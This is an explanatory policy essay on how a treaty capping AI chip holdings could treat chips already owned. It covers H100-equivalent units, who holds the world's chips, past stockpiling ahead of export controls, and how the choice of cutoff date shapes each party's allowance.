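# Grandfathering and baseline declarations for AI chips held before a treaty limit

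## Why chips already held need their own rules

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), is a processor specialised for training AI models or running them after training. Researchers who want states to slow the development of more powerful AI often propose limiting how many of these chips a country may make or hold, or what it may do with them. No such limit exists. If states agreed on one, companies would already have installed millions of chips and ordered more, and negotiators would have to decide what happens to those chips.

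One common answer is grandfathering, which gives existing holdings, or existing holders, easier terms than new ones. The word comes from laws in the American South after the Civil War that excused men from new voting tests if their grandfathers had been able to vote. An agreement that grandfathers chips needs a record of the starting point, called the baseline declaration. This is a party's first formal statement of what it holds and where, and inspectors measure later changes against it.

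The rules for chips already held may determine most of the agreement's effect, because the stock of AI chips is growing fast and a few holders own much of it.

### Why limit chips, and which limit

AI models improve through more computation and through better algorithms. An algorithm can be sent by email, but a frontier training run takes thousands of chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, and five designers supply most of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their case for verification on these facts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants AI development halted before it produces systems far more capable than people. Chips are also easier to track because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants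 in Taiwan. The research organisation Epoch AI has used this to trace them through customs records, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

Limiting chips is still only a rough way to limit AI. Better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model each year on the same hardware, so a fixed limit on chips restricts AI less over time. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft also restricts some AI research.

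A treaty can limit how many chips are made each year or how many a party holds, regardless of when they were made. Grandfathering concerns the second kind of limit, a cap, which is an agreed maximum on the chips or computing capacity a party may hold. A production limit does not restrict chips already made, so even if every chip factory stopped tomorrow, existing data centres would keep running.

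Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales grow at a steady 2.5-fold a year, capacity sold more than a year ago makes up 1/2.5, or 40%, of all capacity sold to date. The last twelve months account for the other 60%, and the last two years for 84%. At that rate, the stock would grow to two and a half times its starting size during a year of treaty negotiations.

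A treaty needs a cutoff date, and the chips a party holds on that date count as its existing stock. Moving the date by a few months can change whether a large part of the world's chips counts as existing stock.

Limits on new production and limits on total holdings also favour different countries. *AI American Dream*, Feith's testimony of June 2026, quotes an Institute for Progress estimate that puts that year's production at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's leading designer. (The B300 is a later and more powerful Nvidia chip than the H100.) Under a ban on new production, the United States would lose far more output but keep its lead in installed chips. Under an equal cap on holdings, set anywhere between what the two countries have now, the United States would have to switch chips off while China went on building. Either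 government seems unlikely to sign the version that suits the other, and much of the room for compromise lies in how a treaty treats existing chips.

### Measuring computing capacity

Analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents because a simple count would treat an old, slow chip as equal to a new one. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. "16-bit" is the length, in binary digits, of the numbers the chip works on. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips process them faster. At 8 bits the H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is the specification Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses.

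A second measure, total processing performance, allows for this by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length. For an H100:

990 × 16 = 15,840

Using the 8-bit rating gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is the same figure except for rounding. So a seller cannot make such a chip look more or less powerful by quoting its speed in another number format.

Epoch AI's H100-equivalent is based on 8-bit operations. By that measure, a TPUv7, a recent Google chip, does about 2.3 times the work of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* database, halving the bit length doubles the speed of most chips, so the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the unit usually produce similar totals. The totals would differ for a chip that breaks this pattern, so a treaty would have to specify the bit length.

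A bigger weakness is that the unit is based on paper specifications. It leaves out memory and the speed at which chips pass data to one another, both of which matter a great deal for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per H100-equivalent therefore grew about 1.8-fold. A party that replaced old chips with new ones while keeping its total fixed could gain a good deal of capacity without changing its declared figure.

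The choice of unit also matters politically, because a cap on the number of chips would constrain China more than a cap on H100-equivalents. By 何's account of the Epoch data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

### How many chips there are, and who holds them

By the end of 2025, the leading designers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of these were running, or about 12 million if installation takes two quarters. The other 4 to 8 million had been delivered but were not yet running. They belong to what a treaty would call the pipeline, which also includes chips that are on order, in fabrication, or in transit on the cutoff date.

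Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s, each running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, would take about 29 days to reach that limit. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would together take about two minutes. These chips are scattered over hundreds of buildings and come in several incompatible designs, so nobody could use them all for one training run, but a limit that applied only to new production would leave all of that capacity untouched.

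The total has certainly risen since. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If sales kept to the 2.5-fold trend throughout 2026, the cumulative total would be near 50 million at the end of the year, though this is only an extrapolation.

Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest "hyperscalers" (operators of very large data centres). Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, less than any one of the top American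 hyperscalers.

Most of the companies best known for their models are not on that list. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that these two companies and xAI, which owns most of its chips, together accounted for about 20% to 30% of world capacity at the end of 2025. Under a cap on holdings, most of a state's chips would therefore belong to its cloud companies, whoever was training models on them.

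Epoch has published two kinds of figures by country. The 5% above is a share by owner. By location, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, as Bogaart and colleagues report, and 何 gives an American share of 78% for the first half of 2026. A data centre that an American company runs in another country counts as American by owner and as foreign by location. A treaty would have to pick one basis. Location seems more natural, since inspectors visit buildings and governments have authority over their own territory, though China's total would then leave out the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

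The ownership figures exclude chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* study estimates these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world stock. Including the median estimate would raise the Chinese share from 5% to roughly 8%.

These numbers are uncertain because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, so the estimates draw on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span about a factor of two. The interval for Google's TPUs is narrower, running from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents around a central estimate of just under 4 million. The sales totals do not subtract retired chips, which probably matters little while the stock is so young. The ownership estimates leave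 out unsold inventory at Nvidia and other vendors. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page, they also date a chip from when the vendor books the revenue, when the chip may be with a server assembler rather than its eventual owner.

Outside estimates that are uncertain by a factor of two are accurate enough to show the broad distribution of chips, because the American share is seven times the Chinese one. They are far too imprecise for setting a cap, since a state that could plausibly claim either 3 million or 6 million H100-equivalents could double its allowance by choosing the higher figure. States therefore still need to declare their holdings, though outside estimates can expose a wildly inaccurate declaration.

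### The politics in late 2026

Slowing AI down has become a much more mainstream idea. During 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and some had voiced their fears for years. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who in 2015 described superintelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They also report that Elon Musk explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him. This is the usual case for a treaty, since a company or country that stops alone loses its place in the race.

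The United States and China have discussed AI incidents in their talks. In September 2026, worry about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full headline also says not to count them out. But discussing incidents is still far from discussing how many chips each side may keep, and as of early December 2026 no state had accepted a limit on its AI chips.

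Most of the few draft treaties by researchers and campaigners limit the use of chips, not the number held. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, the coalition would locate and register existing chips and track new ones. Other drafts also cap the computation used to develop a model and ask states to report where their large concentrations of hardware are. A limit on use can apply equally to everyone's chips, so its drafters can postpone the question of who may keep how many, which a cap on holdings has to settle. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and a cap on holdings would require more, since it would write each country's relative position into the text.

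### Four treatments and three invented parties

A treaty with a cap could treat existing stock in four basic ways:

- **Freeze:** each party may keep as much as it held on the cutoff date, and no more.
- **Exemption:** existing chips stay outside the cap, which applies only to chips acquired later.
- **Phase-down:** a party may keep its existing chips at first, but the permitted amount shrinks on a fixed schedule.
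- **Discount:** existing chips count towards the cap at less than their full capacity, so that an old H100 might use up half a unit of allowance.

Drafters can combine them, and each has precedents in arms control or environmental law. They produce very different results from the same starting point, which is easiest to see with fixed numbers. The three parties below are invented. Each loses 20% of its original stock a year as chips wear out or stop being worth their electricity, so that without replacements nothing would remain after five years. (How long real chips last is a matter of dispute.)

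| Party | Existing stock, in H100-equivalents | Retired each year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 2 million |
| B | 2 million | 400,000 |
| C | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Party A represents a country that built a large stock early, B a serious rival, and C a state that has barely begun. The five-to-one ratio between A and B is slightly lower than the actual ratio between the United States and China, which is about seven to one when chips are counted by where they are located. A retires as many chips in a single year as B owns in total, so a rule on whether A may replace its old chips matters as much to B as the size of the cap.

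## How buyers stockpile before a restriction takes effect

If a treaty bases each party's allowance on the chips it holds at the cutoff date, a chip bought before that date both runs AI models and raises the buyer's allowance. Front-running means buying or building more before a restriction takes effect, to escape the restriction or to raise one's baseline. Chinese companies have front-run American export controls several times since 2023, and those episodes are the best available guide to what chip buyers would do ahead of a treaty.

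### When one more chip is worth buying

A holder buys one more chip before the cutoff if

V + sQ > P

V is the value of using the chip, P is its price, Q is the value of one unit of permanent allowance, and s is the share of the baseline that turns into allowance. Suppose the chip costs $30,000, using it is worth $25,000, and a unit of allowance is worth $15,000. Without a treaty nobody buys this chip, because it costs $5,000 more than it is worth. With a treaty, the allowance has to make up the $5,000:

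s > (30,000 − 25,000) / 15,000 = 1/3

| Rule | s | Value of the chip plus allowance | Gain or loss at a price of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought now earn no allowance | 0 | $25,000 | −$5,000 |
| Allowance is a third of the baseline | 1/3 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Allowance is half of the baseline | 1/2 | $32,500 | +$2,500 |
| Allowance equals the baseline (a freeze) | 1 | $40,000 | +$10,000 |

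Under a freeze, a chip becomes worth buying if its user values it at more than $15,000, even though it costs $30,000. Halving everyone's allowance reduces the incentive to stockpile but doesn't remove it.

In the running example, suppose Party B buys 500,000 extra H100s before a freeze. It pays $15 billion and gets $12.5 billion worth of use, so for a net cost of $2.5 billion it raises its permanent allowance from 2 million to 2.5 million. The extra allowance is worth $7.5 billion. Party A might not need to buy anything, because delaying one year's retirements until after the cutoff would raise its baseline by 2 million. The main cost would be electricity for the old chips.

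Buyers also have to guess whether there will be a treaty at all. If the treaty they anticipate is a freeze, a 40% chance of it happening makes the allowance worth 0.4 × $15,000 = $6,000, which is enough to justify the purchase. A 30% chance makes it worth $4,500, which is too little. With these numbers, front-running starts once buyers put the chance of a freeze above one in three, which could be long before anyone signs.

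Two things could weaken the incentive to stockpile. The first is that companies buy most chips, while a treaty would probably give the allowance to states, so a company has reason to stockpile only if it expects its government to pass the allowance on. A government that wanted a higher baseline could make up for this with a subsidy of a little over $5,000 a chip. The second is that the rush would push up prices. At $35,000 a chip, stockpiling is profitable only if s exceeds two thirds, and at $40,000 it is unprofitable even under a freeze. If factories could not expand quickly, a worldwide rush would do more to raise prices than to increase the total number of chips, though rich buyers would still end up with a larger share.

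Export controls give the buyer no allowance, so s is zero in the episodes below. V rises, because a chip is worth more to a company that cannot buy another next year. These cases are therefore evidence only of stockpiling to escape a restriction. A treaty that turned holdings into allowances would give buyers a second motive, which is to secure a larger allowance.

### Nvidia's chips for China, 2023

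In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with weaker versions that complied with the rules, the A800 and H800. By August 2023 Chinese companies feared that the United States would ban these too and were trying to stockpile them, Data Center Dynamics reported. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia processors for 2024. These figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023).

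The new rule came on 17 October. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered both chips and would take effect thirty days after publication. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and tried to use the thirty days to ship some of the orders for 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Lim (2023) in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. This put more than $5 billion of orders for 2024 at risk.

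So buyers had at least ten weeks of informal warning but only six days of formal notice. They got the chips they had ordered for 2023 but stood to lose most of those they had ordered for 2024. After the rule took effect, China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage by early 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

It is much less clear that the orders were a stockpile. Nvidia said at the time that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Nvidia's sales fit that explanation fairly well. In the quarter that ended on 29 October 2023, customers billed in China accounted for $4.0 billion of Nvidia's $18.1 billion in revenue, or 22%, up from 19% a year earlier. Revenue from China had grown 3.5-fold,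 but worldwide revenue had also grown about threefold because ChatGPT had set off a boom in demand everywhere.

Buyers probably did fear a ban, but the evidence for this is much stronger in their orders than in deliveries. Nvidia told investors that the rule would do little near-term harm because worldwide demand was strong, which suggests that the company could easily sell the same chips elsewhere. Chinese companies that wanted a stockpile had to compete with other buyers for a limited supply.

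### Memory chips, 2024

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. It accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Huawei designs its own Ascend AI processors but relied on foreign suppliers for the memory.

Buyers had months of warning before the US announced controls on high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had been buying more of it since early 2024 in anticipation of the controls, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024). One of Reuters's sources said that China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year. Reuters also reported in August that a package of restrictions was coming. The US government announced the controls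 on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December.

Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between those two dates, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. That is 61% of the 11.4 million stacks SemiAnalysis estimates Samsung supplied directly. Counting other suppliers and routes, it puts China's total at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. At that ratio, the 7 million stacks would supply about 860,000 processors, more than the 805,000 Ascends of all types that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion.

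This is the clearest case of stockpiling in the chip trade, because ordinary growth in demand does not produce a jump like that in a single month. The exact number is less certain, because it is one firm's estimate and Patel and colleagues attribute the rush to the month in one sentence and to the whole quarter in another. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as described by the market research firm TrendForce, gives some support. Its sources said Huawei believed it had enough memory in storage for a year's production, and the study suggests that Huawei bought much of it from Samsung before the controls took effect.

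Samsung could deliver because it had failed to win much business from Western designers of AI chips and so had memory to spare. Its rival SK Hynix had sold out for the year, and Micron had stopped selling this kind of memory to China. Chinese buyers had bid against American ones for Nvidia's chips a year earlier, but they were not doing so for Samsung's memory.

Patel and colleagues report that CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, bought years' worth of production tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which had not happened as of September 2025. They also report that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching controls six months after the United States, or never, and that Chinese companies use the delay to rush through orders for equipment. A treaty could easily create similar delays between countries.

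### The H20, 2025

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed a third chip for China, the H20, which went on sale in the first half of 2024. It has roughly a tenth of the H100's computing power for training, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, though it does better at running finished models. Fortune (2025) reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for about $12 billion. Those estimates give a rough idea of normal demand, which we lack for the memory chips.

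ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. According to KrASIA, they then asked Nvidia for about a million more H20s, roughly a full year's supply, to be delivered by the end of May 2025 if possible. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* puts all Chinese orders in the first three months of 2025 at $16 billion or more. Both figures come from unnamed sources.

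On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. There was no grace period for selling existing inventory, according to the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Buyers had no formal notice, but they had months of informal warning, and Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the rule. It also reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments.

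The $4.6 billion in sales came over about ten weeks, at nearly twice the average rate for 2024. The true acceleration was smaller, since the H20 was on sale for only part of 2024 and sales were presumably above the year's average by the end. An executive at a Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia, "Every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance."

But buyers had another reason to order H20s in those weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had become famous in January for its cheap and capable models, and Fortune attributes the rush of orders to demand for them. Tencent started building DeepSeek into WeChat, its messaging app, in February. Smaller firms in healthcare and education were also buying servers to run the models, and they were probably not all planning around export controls. Nobody has worked out how much of the surge each cause explains. The big companies'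 request for a year's supply by May does look like stockpiling, because a firm that only needed more capacity would have had less reason to ask for all of it at once.

How big this stockpile looks depends heavily on the unit. A million H20s, at a tenth of an H100 each, come to only 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is Party C's entire stock in the running example.

### Overseas capacity, November 2026

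Chinese companies cannot legally import Nvidia's most advanced chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that they were trying to secure more of this capacity before Washington closed this loophole (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026). Reuters said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, other companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia.

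In January the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access, but the Senate had not yet acted. The companies had ten months' warning of a possible law, but the rush began when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive made a crackdown look more likely. Buyers would behave this way if they weighed the value of a purchase by the probability of the restriction.

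No one can say how much the buyers obtained. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources and gave no quantities, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the US agency in charge of export controls issued a new rule only a week later, on 19 November. Without quantities, no one can separate stockpiling from growth either, although the sources described fear of new rules as the motive. Two of them also said traders in China's grey market had started to hoard restricted Nvidia chips.

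Under a treaty that counts chips by location, China could escape its cap by renting capacity abroad, which would not count against its allowance. The Soviet Union did something similar with weapons when it moved equipment out of the area covered by the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

### The American assault weapons ban, 1994

The chip episodes lack a good comparison group, meaning a similar product that the restriction did not cover. The 1994 US federal ban on certain semiautomatic firearms has one. From 13 September that year, the law prohibited their manufacture, sale and possession but exempted any gun made before that date, which is a simple form of grandfathering. People could anticipate the ban because Congress debated it in public.

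*Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999), a study for the US Department of Justice, tracked prices and production before and after the ban. Makers of five groups of assault weapons produced an average of 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993, counting legal substitutes, and about 204,000 in 1994. The extra 113,000 guns equal about fifteen months of normal output.

For comparison, Roth and Koper looked at cheap pistols made by Davis and Lorcin, which the law did not ban. Production of those pistols fell by 35%, from an average of 283,000 a year to 184,000. A general boom in demand for guns would probably have raised production of both types, so the ban is the likely cause of the surge. The comparison is imperfect because people who buy cheap pistols may not be the same people who buy military-style rifles, but no chip episode provides one as good.

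Prices of the banned guns rose by 50% or more while Congress debated the law, because dealers and collectors expected exempt guns to become valuable collectors' items. AR-15 rifles at least doubled in price in the year before the ban, and one make of semiautomatic pistol rose by about 47%. Prices of Davis and Lorcin pistols hardly changed. In the formula's terms, dealers expected a high Q, and s equaled one because every gun made in time was exempt.

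They were wrong about Q. Prices fell sharply within months of the ban, and AR-15s were soon back near their 1992 level. Koper and Roth (2002), in *The Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets*, attribute the fall to the surge in production. In an earlier study, they also point to legal substitutes, since a manufacturer could make a banned rifle legal by shortening the barrel by a few millimetres or replacing the pistol grip with a thumbhole in the stock. The swings are smaller in annual average prices. Rifle prices rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995 before falling back in 1996, and assault pistol prices hardly moved.

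China's stockpiles kept their value better. In 2025 a Hong Kong AI engineer told Nikkei Asia that many large Chinese models still relied on H100s and H800s bought earlier. This is probably because Chinese companies had no close substitute for those chips, whereas American gun buyers could get a nearly identical rifle. If a treaty defined AI chips so narrowly that a small design change put a chip outside the definition, stockpiled chips might lose value as the guns did. But the dealers' mistake did not prevent the surge, because buyers acted on what they expected the exemption to be worth. By the time they learned its actual value, the extra guns existed and were legal.

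### Which restrictions produce a surge

Informal warning seems to matter more than the official notice period. Buyers had at least two months of it in every case, from news reports, debates in Congress or earlier rounds of controls. The government gave no official notice before the H20 rule, but buyers had already received billions of dollars' worth of chips. A formal grace period can still add a lot of late stockpiling, as it did with the 7 million stacks of memory. Cutting the grace period short in October 2023 probably kept a good part of the 2024 orders out of China. A treaty between rival powers would take months or years to negotiate, largely in public, so buyers would have more warning than in any of these cases.

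Stockpiling also depends on whether suppliers can deliver. In the two clearest surges, gun makers doubled their output within a year, and Samsung had memory that few other buyers wanted. Nvidia's chips, by contrast, were scarce in 2023, and China's share of its revenue barely changed. This is mildly reassuring for a treaty on AI chips, since buyers worldwide would be competing for the same production. It would be less reassuring if negotiations dragged on, because production has been growing so fast that a year's delay would allow a very large stockpile.

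A government can also restrain stockpiling by its own companies. In January 2026, according to a report carried by RTÉ, China's government told companies to suspend orders for Nvidia chips while it decided whether to allow them, partly to discourage a rush to stockpile before the decision. It wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American hardware. If a treaty based allowances on existing holdings, a government would instead want its companies to stockpile, and might well pay them to do so.

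All of these restrictions also left earlier purchases alone. The gun law exempted existing weapons, and the export controls did not reach chips and memory already in China. These cases therefore provide no test of whether buyers would have held back if the rules had given late purchases no advantage. The formula implies that many would, since a chip worth $25,000 is a bad buy at $30,000 once s falls to zero. Negotiators can decide which purchases count, even though they cannot keep their talks secret for long and have little control over chip production in the meantime.

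## Choosing the cutoff date

Most of the difficulty in choosing a cutoff date comes from a trade-off between preventing stockpiling and allowing time to prepare. If the date has already passed, parties can't raise their allowances by buying more chips. A future date lets parties prepare their records and inspectors check the count, but it also gives everyone time to stockpile.

### How the possible dates compare

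Suppose Party A owns 10 million H100-equivalents, Party B owns 2 million and Party C owns 100,000 on the day talks become public. They sign a treaty a year later, and it enters into force a year after that. Even without stockpiling, Party A's stock grows by half each year, Party B's doubles and Party C's quadruples.

| Cutoff date | Party A | Party B | Party C | A's stock divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
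| One year before talks become public | 6.7 million | 1 million | 25,000 | 6.7 |
| Day talks become public | 10 million | 2 million | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| Signature | 15 million | 4 million | 400,000 | 3.8 |
| Entry into force | 22.5 million | 8 million | 1.6 million | 2.8 |
| One year after entry into force | 33.8 million | 16 million | 6.4 million | 2.1 |
| Average of three annual totals, ending the day talks become public | 7 million | 1.2 million | 44,000 | 6.0 |

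A later cutoff date helps whoever is growing fastest. In this table the latecomers grow fastest, but in the real world the leaders recently have, with the five American hyperscalers gaining share. If that trend continues, a later date would give the United States a larger share and China a smaller one.

If the cutoff date falls before talks become public, only officials and well-connected companies could front-run it. This date is also the hardest to defend, because ordinary buyers had no warning. Companies keep invoices for tax purposes, but they may have no record of which chips were in which building on a given day. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for a backdated cutoff. It opened for signature in 1968 and used a cutoff of 1 January 1967.

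Setting the cutoff at **the day of the announcement** removes the incentive to stockpile chips afterward, provided buyers believe that negotiators will stick to the date. Holders get fair notice and can count their chips while their information is current. The main weakness is leaks, since chip buyers have usually had months of informal warning before an official announcement.

If the cutoff is the date of signature, parties can agree on declaration forms beforehand and inspectors can count chips that day, so the records are good. But buyers can stockpile chips throughout the talks, and a party that holds back in good faith ends up with a smaller baseline than one that stockpiles.

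Setting the cutoff at entry into force can allow years of extra stockpiling while parties ratify the treaty. A party that is adding chips quickly has a reason to delay ratification if the treaty can't take effect without it. Records of chip holdings should be at least as good at entry into force as at signature.

**A later cutoff date** gives latecomers time to catch up, but richer parties can use the same time to buy more chips. Records would be better than with an earlier date, because inspectors may already be at work. A long delay also gives opponents a chance to undo the agreement. In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and gave exporters 120 days to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That period ran to mid-May, but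 a new administration took office in the meantime and announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

**Averaging over several years** reduces the incentive to stockpile. A chip bought in the last of three years appears in only one of the three annual totals, so it adds a third of a unit to the allowance. At the prices used earlier for the stockpiling formula, that purchase exactly breaks even. If all three years are already over, a new chip adds nothing. Averages also smooth out an unusual year, which makes them attractive for pollution limits, and the American sulphur dioxide programme used the years 1985 to 1987. They suit a fast-growing stock less well, because a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year has a three-year average of only 52% of its latest total. Party C's stock grows fastest, so its average is 44% of its current stock, compared with 70% for Party A. Each party would also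 need three sets of records.

### Control dates in American fisheries

When American regulators restrict access to a fishery, they often give the rights to boats with a record of fishing there, so the first rumour of a restriction gives people a reason to rush in and build a record. Regulators respond by publishing a control date, after which fishing may not count towards future rights. *All Control Dates* (2011), a list for the South Atlantic, goes back to 28 March 1990, the control date for wreckfish.

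A regional fishery council often announces a control date when it begins to consider limiting access, before any rule exists, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date*. The council may later choose a different date or take no action, and it promises nothing to people who were fishing before the date. In a notice with a control date of 13 September 2006, the Pacific council also told groundfish fishers that they might need to preserve records of their participation. The notice therefore discourages late entry and starts the record-keeping.

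One of these notices is closely comparable to a limit on chip holdings, because it concerned how many permits one owner could collect for ships that catch and process fish on board. The Pacific Fishery Management Council warned that it might not let owners keep permits they acquired after 13 June 2017, and that it did not guarantee they could keep their earlier holdings. If a treaty's negotiators gave the same warning, companies that acted on a rumour and bought chips before the cutoff date could not be sure of an allowance either.

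Fishery regulators have differed on whether the cutoff should be the day they announce it or a later day. On 11 December 2005, the council for the waters off Alaska recommended that same day as the control date for Pacific cod. The date had already passed when the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) published the notice about two months later, so nobody could use the gap to build up a record. *Control Date for the Trawl Limited Access Fishery for Yellowfin Sole* likewise uses 13 October 2015, the day the council announced its intent. The council made a similar announcement that October for other trawlers in the Aleutian Islands, but *Control Date for Trawl Groundfish Fisheries in the Aleutian Islands* gives the control date as 31 December, the end of the season, which left more than two months to add to a record. National Fisherman's *New England Council Asks NMFS for Northern Gulf of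 Maine Scallop Permits* reported that the New England council asked for a control date on scallop permits that would be the day NMFS published the notice, possibly not until March.

The value of a control date depends on the council's willingness to keep it, since councils can change their minds. The Pacific council set a control date of 6 November 2003 for trawlers, and its quota programme started in 2011. The programme kept to that date for boats, basing their shares of the whiting catch on their records from 1994 to 2003, but it counted processors' records through 2004. Companies that would have gained from counting later years sued. A judge ruled in 2011 that regulators had not properly considered those years. The regulators reconsidered and kept their dates, and a federal appeals court upheld them in 2016 in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, ending the dispute almost thirteen years after the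 control date.

There is little evidence of how much speculative fishing control dates prevent. NMFS said it wanted to discourage speculative entry into the cod fishery, but that concern doesn't show how fishers behaved. The New England council acted after a rise in fishing and in switching between permit types, but better catches or prices could also have caused that rise. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee could not recall fleets investing ahead of individual quotas to get a bigger share, and explained that doing so was risky.

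That reassurance probably doesn't carry over to chips. A boat bought for a quota that never comes may have few other uses, whereas a company can run models on a surplus chip or sell it. Chip buyers therefore lose less if they guess wrong.

### The American remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States recently wrote a rule that treats new, travelling and installed chips differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. BIS released the rule on 15 November, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and the rule took effect on publication four days later. Buyers had more than four days' warning, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*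 had reported that the rule was coming, and Chinese companies were already hurrying to reserve capacity.

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to restricted customers. Restricted customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or across a linked group, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,840 units per H100, that is about 760 H100s.

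There are three deadlines:

| Situation on 19 November 2026 | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chips not yet shipped | A licence from that day |
| Chips already on their way | A 30-day exception, if the shipment meets certain conditions |
| Data centres already serving restricted customers above the threshold | A licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue |

The last of these comes from section 744.24(b)(3). Data centres must obtain the licence, not just apply for it, within the 90 days, so a slow decision by BIS could hurt an operator that applied promptly. Data centres that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". The American government can refuse to let the owner of a data centre in Malaysia buy more chips, even though it cannot easily shut the data centre down. A treaty organisation with no police of its own might have to rely on similar pressure.

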